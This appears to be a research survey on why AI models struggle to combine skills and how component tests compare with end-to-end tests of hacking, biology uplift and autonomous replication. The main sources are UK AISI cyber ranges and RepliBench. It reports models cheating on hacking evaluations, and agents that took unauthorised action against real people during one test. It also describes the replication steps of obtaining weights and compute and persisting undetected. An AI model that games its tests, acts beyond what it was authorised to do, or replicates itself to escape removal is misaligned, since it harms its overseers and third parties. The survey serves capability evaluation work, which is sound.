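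AI agents can have a similar problem with skill files, which are written instructions that an agent may open when it needs them. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents 82 tasks along with the relevant files, then added 1,000 irrelevant ones. The share of relevant files that the agents opened fell from 73.6 to 27.4 percent. When the same models only had to choose files, they picked 73.9 percent of the relevant ones. The models could recognise the right files but often didn't look for them while doing a task.

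The agents' success rate fell much less, from 51.6 to 38.6 percent with three attempts per task, because strong agents sometimes succeeded without the files. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 opened far fewer of the relevant files but succeeded almost as often. The files helped, but they weren't necessary components for many tasks.

Agents can also open a file and still fail to use its guidance correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10 percent of cases where they had skills available.

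### Skills that interfere with each other

A model can also fail to combine two skills even when it has been told exactly which to use and in what order. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a test of this on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers taught each skill by training a short block of numbers to put in front of the input, without changing the model's weights. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

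With both blocks in front of one input, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent for every model. When the researchers applied the first skill and then applied the second to its output in a new call, accuracy was 88 to 100 percent. The second method uses more computation and makes the intermediate result explicit, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate interference. The researchers looked inside the models for a common mechanism behind the failures and didn't find one.

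They also trained skills alongside particular partners, which raised typical accuracy on the combination to 98 percent in one model and 95 percent in another. Then they replaced each partner with a different block that performed the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90 percent alone, but accuracy on the combination fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent.

These are small models with artificial skills, so little can be inferred from the results about a large model following written instructions. Even the 7-billion-parameter model did much better when the skills came as documents and the two edits affected different parts of a record, though it still had trouble with all six pairs of edits whose order mattered. The replacement result is more widely useful because it shows that two components can pass the same test without being interchangeable. An assessor who has tested one version of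 a model's skill can't assume that an updated version will work with everything the old one did.

### Errors that build up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that is difficult only because it is long. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the researchers supply both the knowledge and the plan, the model can fail only in carrying out the plan.

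In a test of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Small errors accumulate over a long task even if the error rate stays constant, but in this test the rate also rose as the task went on.

To see why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more the model made at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will follow a series of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models coped better with a long record if it was correct, but not if it was full of errors. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer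 was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers without it, while GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 when using it, both with at least 80 percent accuracy.

Those were the best models of 2025. Models from the second half of 2026 can do much harder work, but they still do worse as tasks get longer. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computer tasks into six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88 percent of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47 percent of runs. The weaker GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent of the segments it reached and completed all six in 16 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32.

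Neither benchmark first tests whether the model has each skill separately, so some of these failures may come from a missing skill, and others from interference or a skill the model had but did not use.

### Training on parts and training on wholes

Developers can also train a model to combine skills, though success depends heavily on the training tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They trained some copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as inserting an item in a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on single operations made the model better at those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The hardest tasks required the model to work along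 separate branches and then merge the results.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where training on separate skills produced strong gains that didn't reliably carry over to problems needing two of them. But practice with simple combinations can carry over to more complex ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), including two-part problems in training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on a number puzzle could solve puzzles whose solutions had a structure absent from training, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.

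Researchers disagree about whether a model needs examples of combined skills before it can learn to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems only if its earlier training had included some two-part examples. The paper notes that another team got a model to combine skills it had learned only separately, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

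Yu and colleagues found that the improvement may not extend far beyond the question lengths used in training. Before training, their model had a gap of 70 percent on four-fact questions and 81 percent on eight-fact questions. Training on questions with two and four facts cut the four-fact gap to 25 percent, but the eight-fact gap only to 74 percent. A longer run of about five hours, which included eight-fact questions, cut the eight-fact gap to 36 percent. Someone who has a model's weights may therefore be able to close a gap with little training time, and an argument based on what the model couldn't do before that training wouldn't apply to them.

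### What scaffolding, retries and several agents can fix

Scaffolding is software that divides up a model's work, gives the model tools and controls what text it sees. Scaffolding, retries and several cooperating agents can be used together, and each deals with some causes of failure better than others.

| Cause | Scaffolding | Retries | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't call on a skill | Helps if a separate step chooses the skills | Help if the model sometimes chooses correctly | Help if one agent only has to choose |
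| Steps interfere | Often fixes it by giving each step its own call | Do little if the same steps always clash | Help if each agent sees only its own step |
| Errors build up | Helps by saving and checking intermediate results | Help if someone can tell which step failed | Can nearly eliminate errors that the agents don't share |

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding a step that chose the skill files in advance raised one model's success rate from 42.7 to 58.5 percent with 1,000 irrelevant files present. However, the step may leave out a file that the agent later needs.

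*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies scaffolding that keeps a long document outside the model and lets the model write a program to process it. The program can cut the document into short pieces and send each one to a fresh copy of the model. Each call can then be a familiar task, even when the whole task is new. After training only on short tasks, a model with this scaffolding could do versions 2 to 64 times as long, and it improved more on them than the same model without scaffolding.

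The choice of scaffolding matters for the newest models too. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Retrying a whole task is less efficient than retrying its parts. Suppose a task has two independent parts and a model gets each right half the time. With two attempts at each part, it has a 75 percent chance of getting a given part right and about a 56 percent chance of getting both right. With two attempts at the whole task, each of which succeeds a quarter of the time, it has about a 44 percent chance of completing the task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that retrying the whole task is always worse under these assumptions.

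But retrying a part requires knowing which part went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in only 7 to 27 percent of long software-engineering runs. The models were much better at telling whether a run contained a mistake.

Cooperating copies of a model have produced the longest error-free runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into the smallest possible steps, had several model calls vote on each step, and flagged suspicious answers. It made more than a million moves without an error. Sinha and colleagues, however, found that voting extended their models' runs only slightly.

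Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested how far one model could get while keeping track of everything itself. It had to compute a digital fingerprint of a text through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs, some abandoned during development, produced no answer, so a fifth of all runs succeeded. Success also depended on the model having access to its earlier reasoning. In a harder version, other copies of the model did the arithmetic and voted on the results. Voting removed most arithmetic errors, but it couldn't help when the main model passed on the wrong number.

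### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

The gap on a harmless task can't be used to estimate the gap on a dangerous one, because gaps vary too much even among harmless tasks. The models that had almost no gap on two-fact trivia had a large one on questions like the one about mopping. In the work by Yu and colleagues, one model's gap on four-fact questions ranged from 38 to 93 percent depending on how it had to use the dates. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines.

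Harmless tests are easier than dangerous tasks in some ways. The researchers often supply the plan, every step has a checkable answer, and nobody is trying to stop the model. An agent that can add 2,000 numbers may therefore still be unable to keep a copy of itself running for a month. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

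In other ways the tests are harder than real work. A model that has to add numbers without tools fails after one slip, whereas an agent doing real work could write a short program to add them. Real tasks may also offer several ways to succeed, and an agent may be able to notice and undo a mistake. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that tests of separate skills may miss skills that a model has only in the context of a larger task. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

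The causes of failure are more likely to carry over to dangerous tasks than the numbers are. A long list of irrelevant files could distract an agent on any task, and a separate step for choosing files could help it just as much. But some remedies depend on conditions that a dangerous task may not provide. Voting works best when a step has one right answer, and retrying works only if the first failure doesn't end the attempt, as it would if the agent lost its account after one suspicious payment.

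The most informative harmless test is built to resemble the dangerous task. It should have about as many dependent steps, require the same switches between skills, and allow the same tools and the same chances to recover from mistakes.

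## Comparing component tests with end-to-end tests of dangerous capabilities

A component test evaluates one skill by itself, while an end-to-end test makes the system carry out the whole task in one run. Tests that use trivia and arithmetic can show that models have difficulty combining some skills, but not how far a model would get in a real attack, so testers have built imitations of dangerous tasks. In hacking, biology and autonomous replication, they have measured both the separate skills and something close to the whole task, so one can check how well the component results predicted performance on the fuller task.

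Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested advanced models since November 2023.

### Separate hacking tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI's component tests for hacking are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Tasks at the hardest of the four levels typically require a human to have more than ten years' experience. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk, describes capture-the-flag tasks as unrealistic, fairly simple, and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

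One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. On the separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

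Counting the steps a model completes gives a very different picture of progress from counting full completions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. The leading publicly available models had at first made hardly any headway in a simulated attack on a company, but a year and a half later they could complete more than half of it. On The Last Ones, the number of full completions remained zero until April 2026.

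By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so luck could explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos.

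The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had never finished it, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections. A failed end-to-end test gives little evidence about a component that the model never reached.

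Scores on separate tasks predicted results on the ranges only roughly. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close on both. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4 percent on the expert tasks. Separate-task scores were a poor guide for other pairs of models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell behind both Opus 4.5 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

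### Zero Energy

AISI planted a route for the models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy, a better-secured network. Zero Energy took five months to build with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The aim was to gain administrative control of the network's research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding one run cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five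 hours*.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network ran automatic protection software, but nobody, human or AI, responded to signs of an intruder. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI described their starting position as one of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

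Other conditions may have made it harder. Zero Energy had no real users for an attacker to deceive, and none of the neglected old systems that build up in a real company. The models also had no internet access.

The result therefore supports the claim that a model without safeguards can take over a small, well-secured network if it starts with access to the inside and nobody responds. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that this doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

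Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran both component and end-to-end tests on GPT-6 Astra. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once, but averaged 59 percent on scenarios that required a full attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, averaged 27 percent on those scenarios. On AISI's end-to-end test, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded every time. So whether a model can carry out a whole attack depends on the attack and the network.

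| Model | Separate tasks | End-to-end tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | All six of AISI's longest tasks, every time | The Last Ones: 6 of 10; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% of attempts at expert-level tasks | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of Irregular's 22 challenges, at least once | Irregular's scenarios: 59%; Zero Energy: 11 of 11 |

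Counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard. A model that succeeds in one of five attempts gets full credit, but a long attack may need many such successes in a row.

### How long the whole took to follow the parts

The estimated lag between success on component tests and success on an end-to-end test depends on what counts as success on the components. If one success on any of AISI's expert-level tasks is enough, the lag was at most about a year, because the first such success came no earlier than April 2025 and the first completion of The Last Ones came in April 2026.

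But one success on a hard task doesn't show that a model can do each step of a particular attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has more direct evidence. AISI tested models separately on each of the first three stages of a nine-stage range. The models were getting better at the easiest stage, but their success rates on the other two remained low. The strongest models of autumn 2025 therefore couldn't reliably do even the early steps one at a time. If the steps in The Last Ones were about as hard, the first model to complete the whole chain came at most about six months after models could do each step. Much of the apparent difficulty with combining skills in 2025 may have been a lack of the individual skills.

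Models took longer to complete the chain reliably. In May 2026, the newer Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's longest separate tasks, each of which would take an expert over eight hours, but it finished The Last Ones only 6 times in 10. By November, the two Astra models were solving Zero Energy every time. They would probably also solve The Last Ones, the easier network, every time. If so, reliable performance on the chain followed reliable performance on the parts by about six months at most.

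A third estimate comes from models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that the best of these in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched on the separate tasks a closed model released four months earlier, but matched on the ranges one released nearly seven months earlier. This suggests that the delay is about three months longer for whole attacks. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

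These figures may not hold in other conditions, since they all come from a period of very fast progress and from networks without active defenders. Still, as a rough rule for hacking, once some model can reliably do the parts of an attack in isolation, an assessor should expect a model to manage the whole attack within a year, and quite possibly much sooner.

### Expert answers and novice hands

In biology, a person usually has to do the physical work, so a person and a model carry out the whole task together, but the component tests mostly measure the model alone.

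On those tests, models had overtaken experts by 2025. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent, while the best models scored up to about 61 percent. On questions about why a biology experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44 percent and the best models a little over 80 percent. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts at diagnosing problems from photographs.

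*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether beginners do much better in the laboratory with a good model than without one, as these results might suggest. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The people who judged success didn't know which group each participant was in.

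Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. A doubling of the chance of finishing lies well within it, and would have meant about ten people with AI finishing instead of five. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main outcome.

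The intermediate results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, a somewhat larger difference than chance would usually produce. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results best support a modest benefit that might be zero, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

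The gap between the expert scores and this result has at least two causes. First, some components were weaker than the tests suggested. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. AISI had also found that models could retrieve the pieces needed for a digital DNA design task but struggled to assemble them in the right order. Second, the component tests left out what the person contributes, such as knowing what to ask, noticing a wrong answer and working carefully by hand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text doesn't.

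Tests of written work by novices lie between the two. AISI found that the odds of writing a workable experimental plan were 4.7 times as high for novices with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This isn't directly comparable with the 1.4 from the laboratory, because odds ratios exaggerate differences when success is common. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate. But even 2.7 is above the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task, so AI seems to have helped novices more with writing a plan than with carrying one out.

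Such tests can also give away part of the task, which can hide an advantage of using AI as well as a weakness. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on written and computer-based tests. For one long design problem, the organisers gave participants a key published paper. They acknowledge that this probably made AI look less useful, because a model could have helped participants find the paper.

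AISI was more positive about its own laboratory studies, in which novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is hard to interpret, because persistent people might both ask more questions and finish more experiments. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best available, so it can't show that current models give beginners little help. It does show that expert-level scores on written tests were a poor guide to how much a beginner could do with the same generation of models.

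### RepliBench and what came after it

RepliBench, which AISI introduced in April 2025, is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate autonomously. Its four parts cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

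AISI has tracked scores on 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines afterwards.

A model that scored 95, 85, 55 and 5 percent on the four parts would average 60 percent, but it would almost never replicate if it needed all of them. The lowest score on a necessary component therefore matters more than the average, and the 2025 models' low scores were in the last stages.

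RepliBench also didn't require a model to complete the component tasks together. AISI points out that real replication would require a model to take several actions in sequence without being detected, and that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. A model could pass the installation task on a machine the testers supplied, without having to obtain one, pay for it or avoid suspicion.

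End-to-end demonstrations have followed, though in simplified settings: Palisade's in May 2026, about a year after RepliBench appeared, and Anthropic's that October.

Palisade's best result with models from a year earlier was 6 percent, while models of roughly that generation passed more than 60 percent of AISI's 11 RepliBench tasks. The comparison is inexact because the two tests used different tasks and not necessarily the same models. But using the RepliBench average as the chance of replicating would have given an estimate ten times too high for Palisade's test.

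Palisade's agents also took a pathway that RepliBench only partly covered. They broke into machines, so poor performance on RepliBench's identity checks and cloud purchases would not have stopped them. Palisade's test used weakly defended machines, so it reveals little about how long a copy would last once somebody was trying to remove it. Persistence was one of the weakest components in 2025, and the later success provides less evidence about it than about any other component.

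### Why component tests mislead in both directions

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A component test can be valid for its component and still be a poor measure of the whole capability.

Component tests overstate what a system can do when the tester has done some of the work. Each capture-the-flag task gives the model the right target and guarantees that a weakness exists. In a network, the model has to decide which of 20 computers to look at, remember what it found on the last one, and give up on an approach that isn't working. Similar difficulties appear in general experiments on combining skills. Each component test also starts afresh, so a noisy method that would get an intruder noticed has no effect on later tests.

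Component testing understates what a system can do when the list of components is incomplete. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An assessor who listed the known techniques for attacking such a network and found that the models lacked one might have wrongly concluded that the network was safe from them.

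Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model's best performance, also lowers the scores. AISI limits its separate tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) so that it can compare models over time, and says this limit understates what the models can do. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and expects that results would still improve with more. In 2025, two weeks of work on a model's instructions and tools also raised its score on a set of AISI's hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens the old one needed.

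The difference in token limits also affects the lag. When a model gets 40 times as many tokens for the whole attack as for a separate task, the gap looks smaller than it would under one limit. But an equal limit would be unfair to the whole attack, because 32 steps need more text than one. The best a tester can do is report results at several limits, as AISI does for The Last Ones.

Cheating complicates both kinds of test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that gets the hidden text through a shortcut in the test setup receives credit for a skill it may not have. But finding unintended shortcuts can be a useful skill for an attacker, so testers need to read the record of a run before deciding what its success means.

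### What end-to-end tests leave out

An end-to-end test shows whether the parts can work together in at least one situation, but it always leaves out some of the real task. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got in, has no defenders, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added stronger protections but still had no defenders. Even Zero Energy is a component test for an attack on a company with a good security team, because it leaves out getting in and staying unnoticed.

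These omissions can conceal a conflict between components. An agent that moves quickly when it is free to try everything may be too slow to finish when it has to stay quiet. A test that never penalises noise therefore can't show whether the model could be both fast enough and quiet enough.

Failures in end-to-end tests are ambiguous too. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from its data whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference matters to an assessor because better scaffolding or a human adviser might fix the planning problem but not the missing skill.

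End-to-end tests can also understate the danger. AISI tested what the models could do alone and didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. A person could supply whatever the model lacks, just as the model in Hong and colleagues' study supplied some of what beginners lacked. AISI also regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum, and a bigger budget or better tools might have improved them.

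Testers can't remove every simplification, because a realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would use the internet.

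### Locating the gap

Most of the current evidence compares component tests with end-to-end tests made up of different tasks. AISI's separate tasks are not the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and the biology questions it asked models are not the tasks that the beginners attempted. When scores differ, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from having to combine the parts and how much comes from the end-to-end test having harder parts.

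A better design would test a single chain both ways. Testers would run the model from the beginning, then start it afresh at each of the nine milestones with all the earlier work done correctly. They would use the same version of the model, the same tools and a stated budget. Suppose the model never gets past the fourth milestone in full runs. If it also fails when it starts there, it probably lacks a skill that the next stage requires. If it succeeds from there nine times in ten, it has the skill, and its full runs fail because of something carried over from the earlier stages, such as a cluttered record, a wrong belief about the network or an exhausted budget.

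AISI's tests of the first three stages in isolation were a step towards this. It also plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting into the network. If a model always succeeded from inside and never from outside, Zero Energy's 23 completed runs would be much weaker evidence about the risk to an ordinary company than they first appear. If it succeeded from both starting points, the setup error would hardly matter.

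## Putting a probability on the whole

Tests and expert judgement can supply a probability for each component, but people deciding what to do about a capability want a probability for the whole. Multiplying the component probabilities is correct only if the components are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Without that assumption, the separate probabilities give only a range for the probability of the whole.

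### What the separate probabilities imply

For n components with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them hold lies between two bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest p

The upper bound holds because the whole can't succeed more often than its least reliable component. The lower bound comes from counting failures. If each of ten components succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, each fails in 5, which makes 50 failures in total. Even if every failure falls in a different attempt, the other 50 attempts succeed. Four components that each succeed 60 percent of the time produce 160 failures in 100 attempts, which is enough to spoil every attempt, so the lower bound is zero.

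| Components | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| Ten at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| Ten at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |

The lower bound rises above zero only when the average probability is more than 1 − 1/n, which is 75 percent for four components and 90 percent for ten. This expresses the modal gap in numbers. The bound can be high if every component is very likely, but if we know only that each component is possible, we know at most that none of the probabilities is zero, which guarantees nothing about the whole.

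The guarantee holds only if all the percentages describe the same system in the same setting. With results from two different models, there is no single set of attempts in which to count the failures. The list of requirements also has to be complete, so if the components must be coordinated, that needs its own probability.

### Components with a common cause

Where the answer falls within the bounds depends on how the components are related. Suppose a tester doesn't know whether a new model is strong or weak and considers the two equally likely. A strong model would manage each of four components 90 percent of the time, and a weak one 30 percent of the time. Each component then has an overall probability of 60 percent, but the probability of all four is

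½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33%

This is about two and a half times the 13 percent we get by multiplying four 60 percent probabilities together. The components tend to succeed together because they all depend on the model's strength.

One can get the same answer by taking the components in order. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given that A has happened. Then for any four events, independent or not,

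P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

The first component has a 60 percent chance. Success at it makes the model more likely to be a strong one, so the chance of the second component rises to 75 percent. The third and fourth rise to 84 and 88 percent, and the product of all four is again 33 percent. Multiplying is therefore valid if each figure assumes that the earlier components succeeded, but not if 60 percent is used all four times.

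Dependence can also lower the combined probability. If two components each have a 60 percent chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 36 percent if they are independent, but it can be as low as 20 percent if they conflict, as earning money and staying online might.

### Other pathways and repeated attempts

A capability needs only one working pathway, so each additional pathway can raise the overall probability. If one pathway has a 13 percent chance of working and another has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is between 13 and 23 percent, or about 22 percent if they are independent.

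Repeated attempts work in the same way. An agent that succeeds in 13 percent of attempts has a much better chance over 20 of them:

1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰ ≈ 94%

But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and evidence from METR suggests that they often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would do little for the tasks it always failed, so even 20 attempts might not raise its overall success rate much above two-thirds.

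An agent that "always failed" a task may still be able to succeed at it, though. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10 percent chance of success would fail all six more often than not. Given 20 attempts, the same agent would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. Before applying the formula, an assessor has to ask whether the 13 percent is the chance of success on each attempt or the share of targets that are vulnerable. If it is the share of targets, an attacker gains nothing by attacking one target 20 times but may gain a lot by attacking 20 different ones.

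### A half-life for long tasks

Many dangerous capabilities involve too many steps for anyone to give each its own probability. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler approach, which treats the length of the task as a stand-in for the number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. This is a constant hazard rate, like that of a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay in its second hour than in its first. If T is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50 percent time horizon), then its chance of completing a task of length t is

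P(success) = (½)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The agent should reach 80 percent reliability on tasks about a third as long as T, 90 percent at a seventh of T, and 99 percent at a seventieth.

Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them ruins the whole. The model therefore again multiplies independent probabilities of success, one for each minute instead of one for each component. It also implies that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

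The statistical model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but it fits later figures badly. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon*, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of 27 minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows another check because it estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks by themselves. Tasks in the second band were twice as long as those in the first, so the statistical model predicts that the second band's success rate should be the square of the first's.

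| Agent | Starting figure | Constant hazard predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% at 59 minutes | 80% at 19 minutes | 80% at 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes | 80% at 93 minutes | 80% at 27 minutes |
| People in METR's tests | 50% at 1.5 hours | 6% at 12 hours | Over 20% at 12 hours |
| OpenAI's agents, March 2026 | 23% at 2–4 hours | 5% at 4–8 hours | 13% at 4–8 hours |
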